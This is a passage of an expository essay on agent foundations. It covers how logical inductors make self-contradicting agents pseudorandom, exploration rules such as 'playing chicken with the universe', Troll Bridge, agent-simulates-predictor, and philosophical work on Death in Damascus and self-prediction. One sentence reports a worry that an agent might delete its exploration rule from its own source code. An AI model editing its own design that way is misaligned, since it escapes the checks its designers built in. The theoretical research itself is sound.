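Let Pᵢ be the price on day i of the sentence "the agent goes left on day i", and let tᵢ be its truth value. For an observer who picks out days with weights wᵢ, as in the definition of pseudorandomness, the inductor's average bias is

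(w₁(P₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ − tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Under the theorem, this quantity has 0 as a limit point, so it gets arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often but does not have to stay close.

If every weight is 1, the average bias is the average price minus the share of days on which the agent went left. The average price tends to p, so the share of lefts must come arbitrarily close to p infinitely often. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 can't go left every day, because the average bias would then tend to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, not zero.

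Other weights rule out the patterns of the counting agents. For the pattern LLLLR, for example, an observer could put all the weight on every fifth day and find only rights. More generally, no efficient rule can pick out in advance an infinite set of days on which the share of lefts stays above or below p by a fixed margin. This guarantee is much stronger than any that a fixed memory provides, because it covers every pattern an observer can compute in polynomial time.

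### Very long runs

However, the share of lefts may swing up and down forever. When a reader asked about convergence, Garrabrant replied that the share need not converge to 1/2 and that the agent might go left many times in a row. He wrote that the behaviour would then "still be unpredictable, just not locally independent".

The runs can be very long because observers take so long to find out what the agent did. To compute its choice on day n, an observer has to reproduce the inductor's calculation for that day. Suppose, for illustration, that no efficient observer can finish this before day 2^n. The agent could then go left every day from day 17 to day 65,535. During that time, efficient observers would learn only what it did up to day 15, and by the end more than 99.9% of its choices would have been lefts. A still longer run of rights could later bring that share below p.

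Recurring Unbiasedness allows such runs if they are hard to predict. If an efficient observer could predict the runs of lefts, it could put all its weight on those days, where the share of lefts would be 1. Whether a particular inductor produces long runs depends on when its prices fall above or below p, which the theorem does not determine.

Garrabrant's claim of pseudorandomness therefore needs a qualification. The strict definition requires the frequency to converge to p for every allowed weighting, including the one that counts every day equally, but Recurring Unbiasedness guarantees only that the frequency keeps returning to p.

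The difference matters in matching pennies, where the opponent sees each coin after the agent plays it. An opponent who bets that the agent will repeat its last choice would win all but the first round of a long run of identical choices.

### Rounds that are far apart

The frequency does converge on widely spaced days. This follows from a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call Unbiasedness From Feedback. Let the days be f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is an increasing function that is easy to compute. It must grow quickly enough that the answer for day f(n) is available by day f(n + 1), with a computation time at most proportional to f(n + 1). If an observer puts all its weight on such days, the inductor's average bias converges to zero. Since the price tends to p, so does the share of lefts on those days.

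If it takes until day 2^n to compute the choice of day n, suitable days are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The next suitable day is a number with 19,729 digits. The guarantee covers only four of the first 65,536 days, and even on the days it covers, it describes only the long run.

Feedback matters because it lets a trader size each bet by its current wealth. Suppose that on the widely spaced days the share of lefts exceeds the average price by a fixed margin at infinitely many times. A trader starts with one dollar and, on each of these days, spends a small, fixed fraction of its wealth on shares in the claim that the agent will go left. Each bet settles before the next, so the trader can always compute its current wealth and can never lose more than its first dollar. If the fraction is small enough, its wealth at those times grows without limit, even if it falls in between. This would exploit the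 market, so such an excess of lefts is impossible, and a similar trader rules out an excess of rights.

Without quick feedback, the trader would have to hold many unsettled shares at once and could not adjust its bets in response to its gains and losses. A run of rights might cancel its profit from a run of lefts before it learned of either. It could still exploit a bias that never goes away, so the proportion of lefts has to keep returning to p.

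The widely spaced choices also pass a test of independence. By each new round, an efficient observer can compute the agent's choices in the previous ones, so it can pick out only the rounds that follow a left. By the theorem, the share of lefts in those rounds still converges to p. The same holds for rounds that follow a right, two lefts and a right, or any other fixed pattern of earlier choices on the selected days. In the long run, an efficient opponent who plays only on the selected days gains nothing from remembering the agent's earlier choices.

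Nobody has shown the same for choices on consecutive days. A designer could try to shorten the wait by adding each choice to the inductor's list of theorems the next day, but Unbiasedness From Feedback requires a fast way to compute the earlier answers, and a record of them does not by itself provide one.

A separate problem is that two choices made on the same day may not be independent. Suppose two agents with a threshold of 1/2 consult the same inductor. If they run the same program, their choices depend on the same sentence, so they always go the same way. If they run different programs, their choices depend on different sentences, each priced near 50 cents. The price of "both go left" would be about 25 cents if the choices were independent, 50 if they always matched and 0 if they never did.

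Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when exactly one of several sentences must be true, their prices add up to about a dollar. This result applies to the four possible combinations of the two agents' choices, but it allows all three of these prices for "both go left". The theorems that determine how often each agent goes left don't determine how often the two make the same choice.

A designer therefore can't assume that two such agents will behave like two independent coin flips. For example, a designer might try to choose evenly among four actions by assigning one action to each combination of the agents' choices. If the agents always made the same choice, two of the four actions would never occur, even though each agent went left half the time.

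### Can an agent defy every prediction?

Philosophers argued about agents that defy predictions decades before logical inductors existed. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considers an agent that values surprising a predictor more than it values the difference between its best and worst actions. He calls such an agent contrapredictive. The agent also knows everything the predictor bases its forecast on and has enough time to work out what follows from it before choosing.

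Suppose the predictor's information implies that the agent will take a certain action. The agent can work this out too and will then take a different action, so the prediction is false. Scriven concludes that this information either contains a mistake or does not imply any particular choice. The agent's behaviour may still follow exact laws. Somebody who learns the full story afterwards can explain the choice, but the predictor could not have inferred it beforehand. Scriven adds that it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way.

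The agent could also use a random device. With n equally likely actions, a predictor would then guess right one time in n on average. If the agent instead successfully duplicates the prediction and violates it, the predictor is never right. The advantage over random choice is largest with two actions and shrinks as the number of actions grows.

Scriven also considers the objection that an agent can't defy a statistical forecast. He replies that if an agent is forecast to choose from a certain group of actions r% of the time, it can choose from that group (100 − r)% of the time instead. This fails when r = 50, because the reversed percentage is also 50 and the forecast comes true. The agent could still falsify that forecast in other ways, such as by always going left. Garrabrant's agent with a threshold of 1/2 also has its balance point at 50%.

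Lewis and Richardson objected in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed without argument that both sides could finish their calculations. The predictor has to take account of the agent's calculations, and the agent has to duplicate the predictor's, so the time each needs depends on the time the other uses. Suppose each needs at least ten more steps than the other. Either can finish if the other's number of steps is fixed, but they cannot both finish.

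Lewis and Richardson call Scriven's assumption the Compatibility Premise. They think it is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It may mean that a powerful enough predictor can finish its calculation against any given agent, and a powerful enough agent can finish against any given predictor. Or it may mean that the same predictor and agent can both finish when matched against each other. Scriven needs the second meaning, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept it. If only the predictor finishes, it predicts correctly because the agent never learns what to defy. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess, and its failure is due to lack of computing time.

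Lewis and Richardson also reject two attempts to escape the problem. The predictor can't succeed by reversing its forecast, because the agent duplicates the final forecast however many times the predictor reverses it. Letting the agent postpone its choice until it finishes calculating doesn't help Scriven either, because the predictor may also take as long as it needs. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, both will then calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

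Garrabrant's agent avoids this race because it receives the predictor's price and only has to compare it with p, so it does not have to duplicate the predictor's work. A predictor that ran the agent to the end would never finish, because the agent would start by running the predictor. A logical inductor can finish because it sets a price without running the agent. The agent and the inductor therefore both finish, but the inductor gives only a probability, whereas Scriven's proof is about forecasts of a definite action.

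The agent can defy only the predictor it consults. If someone else computes the exact price and compares it with p, they know what the agent will choose, and the agent cannot react to their forecast.

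## Trying an action because one is sure not to take it

An agent that never takes an action gets no evidence about what follows from it. If the agent wrongly expects the action to turn out badly, it will avoid the action and may never correct the mistake. In Garrabrant's remedy, the agent predicts its own choices and takes an action whenever its predicted probability of doing so falls below a small threshold.

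### How a maximiser can stay with the worse action

In Garrabrant's example, an agent goes left or right every day. Going left always wins, and going right wins half the time. A plain maximiser uses a logical inductor to estimate its probability of winning with each action, then takes the action with the higher probability. It should end up going left, but it may go right forever.

This is because a bet about an action the agent doesn't take never pays out. The inductor's probability of winning given left is the price of "left and win" divided by the price of "left". To bet on winning given left at 30%, a trader buys one share of "left and win" and sells 0.3 shares of "left". If the agent goes left, the trader gains 70 cents on a win and loses 30 cents on a loss. If the agent goes right, all these shares are worthless, so the trader gains and loses nothing.

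Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It holds the market's probability of winning at about 1/2 if the agent goes right and about 0 if the agent goes left, so the agent goes right. The trader's estimate for right is accurate, and its bets about left are void because the agent didn't go left, so it keeps its wealth and can do the same the next day. A rival trader that bets on winning given left is correct, but its bets are void too, so it never earns the money it would need to move the price.

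Some logical inductors therefore lead the maximiser to go left and others lead it to go right, and the definition of a logical inductor does not exclude the bad ones. Calibration does not exclude them either, because it concerns only the days on which the maximiser goes left, and with a bad inductor it never does.

An agent that can prove the payoff of going left does not need to try it to find out. If the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved and its prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", the maximiser chooses correctly in games with provable payoffs. The difficulty remains when the agent has to generalise from past experience.

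### Exploration without a coin

Garrabrant's improved agent checks its forecast of itself before it maximises. For a small number ε, such as 0.01, it follows these steps in order:

1. If the probability of going left is below ε, go left.
2. If the probability of going right is below ε, go right.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher probability of winning.

| Forecast of going left | Probability of winning given left | Probability of winning given right | Choice | Reason |
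|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 50% | left | almost sure not to go left |
| 2% | 0% | 50% | right | better chance of winning |
| 98% | 100% | 50% | left | better chance of winning |
| 99.5% | 100% | 50% | right | almost sure not to go right |

Suppose the agent starts with the false belief that right is better. While the belief lasts, the agent goes left exactly when the price of "the agent goes left" is below 0.01, so it behaves like the do-the-opposite agent with p = 0.01. By the Paradox Resistance theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, the price tends to 0.01, and the share of times the agent goes left keeps returning to about 1%.

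The agent wins on each of those days, so the trader that holds the probability of winning given left near 0 loses money. It cannot stop betting on just those days, because no efficient trader can pick them out in advance. Its losses would grow without limit, so it must eventually run out of money, and that probability rises towards 1.

The agent then prefers left and goes right only when the price of "the agent goes right" is below ε. That price tends to ε in turn, so the agent goes left with frequency 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, it goes left 99% of the time and wins 99.5% of its rounds. As before, the share of rounds in which it goes right is guaranteed only to keep returning to ε, and long runs without exploration remain possible.

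The agent has to actually take the inferior action. One reader suggested subsidizing traders that would keep the probability of every action above ε, without making the agent act on those probabilities. The conditional probabilities would then be well defined, but the bets about left would still be void, so the trader with the false opinion would lose no money.

### Copying what the agent did if it won

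Garrabrant was more excited by a variant that keeps the exploration steps but replaces the last step. The agent estimates the probability that it took each action, given that it won, and copies that distribution, instead of working out which action makes winning more likely.

This looks as if it should move towards left only gradually. If the agent goes left with probability q, it wins with probability q + (1 − q)/2, so the probability that it went left given that it won is

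q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q / (1 + q).

Starting from q = 1/2, repeated copying gives 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on. But the agent's forecast has to be right about the agent that uses it, so a value of q can last only if copying leaves it unchanged. Copying changes q to 2q/(1 + q), which equals q only when q is 0 or 1. The exploration steps keep q between ε and 1 − ε. At q = ε, copying would raise the probability of left, so the agent can't settle there. It settles at 1 − ε, like the maximiser with exploration.

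A deterministic program can copy a distribution by going left whenever the price of "left" is below its price conditional on winning. If the probabilities are coherent, this agent makes the same choice as the maximiser every day because, by Bayes' rule, winning is evidence of having gone left exactly when left makes winning more likely than right does. Garrabrant guessed that the variant might learn somewhat more slowly, since the inductor takes longer to learn to predict a more complicated program, but he did not expect a meaningful difference.

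### Why ε cannot simply shrink to zero

A fixed ε is a problem when some actions are dangerous. An agent that makes a million decisions with ε = 0.01 will take a disastrous action about ten thousand times on average. An obvious improvement is to lower ε over time, so that the agent explores less as it learns more.

Garrabrant showed that this fails for every rate of decline that is quick to compute, even a very slow one. Take ε = 1/log₂ n on day n, which is still about 1/20 on day one million. On days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, ε is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and if the series of days continues in this way, these values add up to only 1. Three traders can then spoil the agent's choices on these days:

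- A trader with almost all the money in the market holds the expected payoff given left at 0. The agent never goes left on these days, so its bets are void.
- Another trader keeps the price of "the agent goes left" slightly above ε, so that the exploration step does not apply. It buys shares that turn out worthless, but at one share a day it loses little more than a dollar in total.
- A further trader keeps the expected payoff given right slightly above 0, so that right looks better than left. Its prices are so low that it too can lose only a limited amount.

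The agent now goes right on each of these days, no matter how good going left would have been. No other trader can profit from the mistake, because the mispriced bets that matter are void. With a fixed ε of 0.01, the trader that blocks exploration would lose a cent a day without limit, so it could not continue.

The agent may still explore as intended on other days. But it needs to explore infinitely often on every subset of days that is simple to compute, and with any declining ε, total exploration is finite on some sparse subset.

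Garrabrant says that an agent can meet this need by deliberately exploring infinitely often on each such subset, while the share of days on which it explores still tends to zero. This is possible because the simple subsets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent could explore once on a day in subset 1, then once each in subsets 1 and 2, then once each in subsets 1, 2 and 3, and so on, with ever longer pauses. Each subset comes up infinitely often, and the pauses make exploration rare overall. The schedule itself must not be quick to compute, or the days it leaves out would form a simple subset with no exploration.

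### Playing chicken with the universe

The rule of taking an action because one is sure not to take it predates logical inductors and began with agents that use proofs instead of probabilities. Benson-Tilsen explains why those agents needed it in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014). UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy with the best expected outcome given that its own algorithm follows that policy.

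Benson-Tilsen's example is an agent that chooses between taking 5 and taking 10. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the 10, I get 10" and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent can prove that it will not take the 10, it can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 0". Benson-Tilsen calls such statements spurious counterfactuals.

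Spurious proofs can lead the agent to take the 5 through Löb's theorem, which says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. Let φ be "the agent takes the 5". If φ is provable, so is "the agent does not take the 10", and therefore "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". An agent that finds this proof before the correct one will compare 0 with 5 and take the 5. So if φ is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that it will. The argument works only if the agent knows enough about the order of its search to be sure that it finds the spurious proof first.

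In April 2011, Vladimir Nesov found a repair, which was to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Vladimir Slepnev published it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, with a proof that it works. His agent can ask an oracle whether a formal system such as Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence. The agent first "plays chicken with the universe", which means that if the system proves the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it looks up the proven payoff of each action and chooses the best.

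Slepnev tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. One box contains 1,000 dollars. A second contains 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor predicts that the agent will take only the second box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take only the second box or both boxes, and the predictor is perfect because it runs the agent's own program. The formal system proves from the description of the game that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields 42. Taking one box would then have two different payoffs, so the system would prove that the agent does not take one box. But the agent takes any action that the system proves it will not take, so it would take one box, and the system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the agent takes one box and gets the million.

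The chicken step never happens if the system is sound, but its presence is enough to stop the system from proving what the agent will not do. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a class of simple agents that know their search order, playing chicken or something equivalent is the only search strategy sure to find the best action. He was still not satisfied with it, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule from its source code if it could. The rule also does not transfer easily to probabilities. With the 2013 probability function of Christiano and his co-authors, a rule of taking any action that has probability 0 might only raise that action's probability to something infinitely small.

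*Troll Bridge*, a post about a decision problem described below, describes four rules, ranging from playing chicken to ordinary exploration. An agent can take an action if it proves that it will not, if the action has probability 0, if the action has probability below ε, or at random with probability ε. The first two rules keep the agent's reasoning about each action meaningful. The last two also make the agent take each action often enough to learn from it. Under the third rule, the agent's own forecast provides the pseudorandomness, whereas ordinary random exploration needs an external source.

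### Kosoy's pseudorandom source

In 2016, Vanessa Kosoy also wanted agents that cannot predict themselves too well, but she supplied the irregularity separately. Her agents use optimal predictors to estimate the results of computations. An optimal predictor is an efficient algorithm whose average error is at most negligibly larger than that of any other efficient algorithm. Two optimal predictors may still disagree about the payoff of an action the agent never takes, just as two logical inductors may. An earlier post in the series, *logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes*, gives a sufficient condition for them to agree about an action's payoff even in cases where the agent takes a different action. Kosoy interprets a condition of this kind as a limit on how well the agent can predict itself.

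The usual way to choose randomly among three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 is to draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, then take the first action if the number is below 0.2, the second if it is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the third otherwise. Kosoy replaces the drawn number with the value of a fixed function that efficient predictors cannot distinguish from a uniform random number. She proves that a function whose values are drawn independently at random has this property with probability 1.

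She then proves that if every action has at least some minimum probability, an agent that chooses this way satisfies the condition on self-prediction. Because her predictors use randomness themselves, she uses matrices instead of ordinary conditional probabilities. The condition is that the lowest eigenvalue of a certain matrix is not too close to zero.

Kosoy's theorem assumes an unpredictable function and shows that it makes the agent's choices unpredictable too. Garrabrant's rule needs no such function, because a confident forecast triggers the action that makes the forecast wrong. One reader still thought the two approaches were close. Kosoy's agents choose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best, and a "temperature" controls how evenly they spread their choices. The reader described playing chicken as the very-low-temperature case. Kosoy agreed that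 she was more or less formalising ideas the reader had already written down.

### A weak predictor misses the explorations

An agent that explores unpredictably can learn the wrong lesson when its environment contains a predictor. In the problem "agent simulates predictor", the agent can do everything the predictor can and more. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists posts about the problem, including one in which Slepnev posed it as an example. In a version for logical inductors, the agent gets $1,000 for taking action 2, plus $1,000,000 times the predictor's probability that the agent takes action 1. An agent that reliably takes action 1 gets $1,000,000 a round once the predictor has learned this.

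Now suppose the agent explores with ε = 0.01. The predictor is too weak to predict which days the agent will explore, so the probability it assigns depends only on the agent's usual behaviour.

| Usual behaviour | Predictor's probability of action 1 | Payoff on days with action 1 | Payoff on days with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| action 1 | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| action 2 | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

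In both rows, action 2 pays 1,000 dollars more. An agent that starts with action 1 discovers this on its exploration days and switches to action 2. The predictor adjusts its forecast, and the agent's average payoff falls from 990,010 dollars to 10,990. Further exploration doesn't help, because trying action 1 on a rare day costs 1,000 dollars and leaves the forecast unchanged.

Garrabrant found the same failure with a predictor that is as strong as the agent because it uses the same logical inductor. The agent knows the forecast before it acts, and exploring does not change the forecast. He concludes that an agent can take the same action in two different ways, by exploring or by maximising, and that one may be more predictable than the other. The agent learns from explored actions and then applies what it learned to deliberate ones.

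The problem also affects cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose an agent that cooperates faces an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent does not foresee the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent gains from them. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent then learns to expect defection. If the opponent could foresee the explorations, the agent would instead learn to cooperate, because the opponent would reward exploratory cooperation and punish exploratory defection.

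### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, exploration fails because the environment includes a direct penalty for it. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. *Troll Bridge* credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the problem without the story: one action is worth 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if not, and the other is worth 5.

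In the simplest version, the agent relies on proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose there were a proof that crossing yields −10. If the agent crossed anyway, it must have found a proof that crossing yields a better payoff. The two proofs contradict each other, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable, so the agent wades through the stream instead.

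Refusing to cross is understandable for an agent that acts only on proof, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure. This certainty is a more serious problem once the agent can weigh risks. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0 to everything it can refute, crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and otherwise maximises its expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because that probability was 0. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it refuses to cross even if the penalty for an explosion is only 0.000001.

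The proof also covers an agent that explores at random, provided the troll punishes crossing during exploration. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, it will cross only to explore or because its logic is inconsistent, and the troll punishes both. *Troll Bridge* claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds this argument and stops. One sceptic asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wanted the agent to cross, and thought the use of Löb's theorem needed closer checking.

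A learner that does no logical reasoning can do better. If its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses deliberately and the estimate stays high. If the initial estimate is low, it crosses only to explore, and the troll punishes it each time.

Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent of this design would cross only if something had gone wrong with it. The reply compares this reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. The move looks bad only because the player assumed that making it shows a lack of skill.

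Proof-based agents without the chicken rule can reject good actions because of spurious proofs, but adding the rule exposes them to the Troll Bridge argument. *Troll Bridge* suggests that designers might either develop a full theory of what would follow if a program acted differently than it does, or simply accept that some agents will be vulnerable.

### Other ways to learn about untaken actions

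Ben Pace suggested that it was awful for the exploration rule to need an edge case the agent would only pretend to act on. Garrabrant agreed that it was "pretty awful", but replied that the agent isn't pretending, since it does explore with probability ε. He called exploration the best method available at the time for dealing with spurious counterfactuals.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* proposes making exploration predictable. The agent decides at an earlier stage of its reasoning whether to explore on day n, and estimates the payoffs from its beliefs at that stage. A weak predictor can then foresee the exploration, so in "agent simulates predictor" the agent learns that action 1 pays more. However, the estimates ignore anything the agent works out later, such as a fact that determines whether action 2 earns a large bonus. The post tries to combine the agent's early ignorance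 of its action with its later knowledge of everything else, but its author afterwards reported major flaws, including that the main theorem does not hold as stated.

An agent can also make itself predictable by thinking less. If it avoids calculations that take too much computation for the predictor to reproduce, the predictor can follow its reasoning. Over repeated rounds, the agent can then learn that limiting its reasoning this way and taking action 1 brings the large payment. To learn this, it must care enough about later rounds to accept a lower payoff in the meantime.

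Asymptotic decision theory does not use exploration steps. The agent has a list of models of its environment, each of which predicts a payoff for any policy, such as "always take action 1". It discards models whose predictions don't match the payoff it actually gets. It then finds the highest payoff that any remaining model predicts for any policy, and follows that policy. In "agent simulates predictor", the correct model predicts that always taking action 1 earns a million dollars, so an agent that uses this model takes action 1.

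This optimism works only with a finite list of models. Suppose a button gives an electric shock every time, and the list contains, for every number n, a model on which the button gives n shocks and then pays out forever. After any number of shocks, the list still contains a model on which the next press will pay, so the agent keeps pressing. The theory's original claim that the agent's choices do at least as well as every policy on its list was also false. In a counterexample, an opponent uses the agent's selection method to decide which of two boxes to leave empty, and the agent ends up switching unpredictably between the boxes.

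## Death in Damascus: a choice that looks wrong once it is expected

Garrabrant's agents do the opposite of what they forecast because their designer programmed them to. Some decision problems have the same effect on an agent that isn't programmed this way and just wants the best result. In these problems, the more strongly the agent expects to choose an option, the worse that option looks to it.

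Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, took the standard example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. Terrified, the man rides to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

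Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if he is in the city listed in the book at the appointed time. The man knows that he has an appointment the next day, but not in which city. If he finds himself staying in Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, and if he finds himself heading for Aleppo, he has equally strong evidence that it lists Aleppo.

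### How the forecast changes the values

Suppose the man values survival at 100 and the trip to Aleppo at -10, and Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, whichever city the man ends up in. Under causal decision theory, a rational agent weighs only what its act would cause. The man can't change an entry that Death made weeks ago, so he uses the same probabilities for where Death will be when he evaluates each city.

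That probability depends on where he expects to go. If his probability of going to Aleppo is a, his probability that Death will be in Aleppo is

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

He survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and the other way round. The values are therefore

staying in Damascus: 100(0.1 + 0.8a) = 10 + 80a,

going to Aleppo: 100(0.9 − 0.8a) − 10 = 80 − 80a.

If he is sure he will stay, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 80. If he is sure he will go, staying is worth 90 and going is worth nothing. The two options are each worth 45 when a, his probability of going, is 70/160, or 43.75%. If the trip were free, they would be equal at 50%.

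Under evidential decision theory, a rational agent also treats its act as evidence about things it can't change. An evidential decision theorist reasons that staying gives him a 10% chance of surviving, which is worth 10. If he goes, he has the same chance but must pay for the trip, which leaves 0. He therefore stays in Damascus, and expecting to stay doesn't change his mind.

### Deliberating in small steps

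In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a feedback process. The agent compares its options and becomes somewhat more inclined towards the better one. It then revises its beliefs about the world in light of this new inclination and compares the options again.

For example, suppose the man shifts his probability by one percentage point for every two points of difference in value. He starts 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, so he thinks there is an 82% chance that Death will be there. Staying is worth 82 and going only 8, a difference of 74, so he lowers his probability of going by 37 points, to 53%. Death is now less likely to be in Aleppo, and the gap between the two values shrinks.

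| Step | Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8 | 82 |
| 2 | 53% | 37.6 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 45.6% | 43.5 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 44.1% | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 43.8% | 44.9 | 45.1 |

Each step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 43.75%, whatever the starting point. But the steps have to be small. If the man shifted by two percentage points for every point of difference, he would go from 53% to 23%, then to 89%, and would soon alternate forever between certainty of Damascus and certainty of Aleppo.

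Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, builds a theory of rational choice on Skyrms's work. He argues that a rational agent should not be able to foresee regretting its decision, so the probabilities it assigns to its own acts must be ones that further reasoning would not change. With finitely many acts and situations and a continuous rule for revising beliefs, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist, but not that step-by-step deliberation will reach them. Arntzenius treats the steps only as an aid to understanding, since an ideally rational agent would have such probabilities from the start.

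His own example, which he takes from Andy Egan, has a man called Johnny who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pressing is worth 0. He thinks he is almost certainly not one, so pressing looks good. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press, so if he becomes sure that he will press, his probability of being one rises to 90% and pressing is worth −89. With these figures, the balance is at a probability of 10/99 for pressing, or about 10%. (The paper gives 10/110, at which pressing would still be slightly better than not pressing.)

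### What happens at the balance point

The man in Damascus now thinks there is a 43.75% chance he will go to Aleppo. He has no reason to prefer either city, but he must be in one of them tomorrow.

For Arntzenius, making a mixed decision just means having certain probabilities for one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. He rejects the more natural reading, on which the agent sets a chance device to 43.75% and follows its result. People rarely have such a device, and someone who did would face a different problem, with an option for each setting. He admits that his view is odd, because it makes decision theory a theory of what to believe about one's acts and not of which acts to perform.

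James Joyce, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), also has the agent deliberate until its probabilities are stable, but he does say which acts are rational. Both cities have the same value at that point, so the agent may pick either. When it notices which city it has picked, it will think the other was better. On Joyce's view, it still chose rationally, because it acted on everything it knew at the time.

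Neither view determines how often such an agent goes to Aleppo. An agent can believe that it will go with probability 43.75% without having any mechanism that sends it there 43.75% of the time. For example, a program that reaches the balance point and then breaks ties alphabetically goes to Aleppo, and so would a thousand copies of it in the same position. A single choice gives no frequency to compare with the belief, and going to Aleppo is no more evidence against 43.75% than rain is against a 40% forecast. Only repeated play could tie the belief to a frequency, and the calibration of a logical inductor doesn't help with a single choice because it concerns infinitely many days.

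The program can also keep its belief at 43.75% only while it can't predict how it will break the tie. If it could work out that it would break the tie by choosing Aleppo, its probability of going there would jump to 100% and Damascus would look better again. The stable state therefore depends on the program's logical uncertainty about its own next step.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point in a blog post, *Dicing with death*. If deliberation ends in indecision, something else has to break the tie, and this will look like chance to the agent. He quotes William Harper's remark that the agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". But Death may still be able to predict the outcome. If Death does so with 90% accuracy, the man survives only one time in ten, although he thought that each city was worth 45.

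### Can a deliberating agent have probabilities for its own acts?

All of this assumes that the man can assign a probability to his own act while he is still deciding. Several philosophers deny this. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that almost anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things one can bring about at will, and Isaac Levi's version of the claim became known as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

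One argument for it concerns betting. The odds at which people will bet on an event are a common measure of how likely they think it is. Suppose a diner is almost sure they will order red wine, which they slightly prefer. Someone offers them a ticket for $5 that pays $10 if they order white. The diner buys the ticket, orders white and makes $5. They would have bought it whatever they had believed about their order, because they could make it pay. Spohn and Levi conclude that betting odds for one's own options make no sense, and neither do the probabilities they are meant to measure. Another argument is that these probabilities would be useless, since an agent chooses by comparing the values of its options, not by asking which one it is likely to take.

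In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz found that neither argument rules out self-prediction. Offering the diner a bet gives them a new reason to order white, so it is a bad way to measure what they believed before the offer. That same year, Joyce replied to Levi that beliefs about one's own acts are unusual but legitimate. A deliberating agent doesn't have to base these beliefs on evidence about its past behaviour, because deciding to do something can make it true that the agent will do it.

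Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds several objections to the ban. A diner who in the afternoon assigns probability 1/2 to ordering red wine would have to lose that probability on opening the menu and get a new one after ordering, although no evidence had arrived in between. Diners can also compare their options while they deliberate. They may think they are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to order either than a shot of petrol. Or suppose you study the options, preferences and habits of an unidentified agent, form probabilities for what it will do, and then learn that the agent is you. It would be strange if your probabilities vanished at that moment. A program that analyses source code and then discovers that the code is its own would be in this position.

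The ban would also extend to other beliefs. If Hájek is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, any probability he gives to her worrying is also a probability that he will go. In Death in Damascus, a 45% probability that Death will be in Aleppo implies a 43.75% probability that the man will be there. If he may not have the second probability, he can't have the first, which he needs to compare the cities by causal decision theory. This also answers the charge that a probability for his own act is useless, since he uses it to work out where Death is likely to be.

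### A coin for sale

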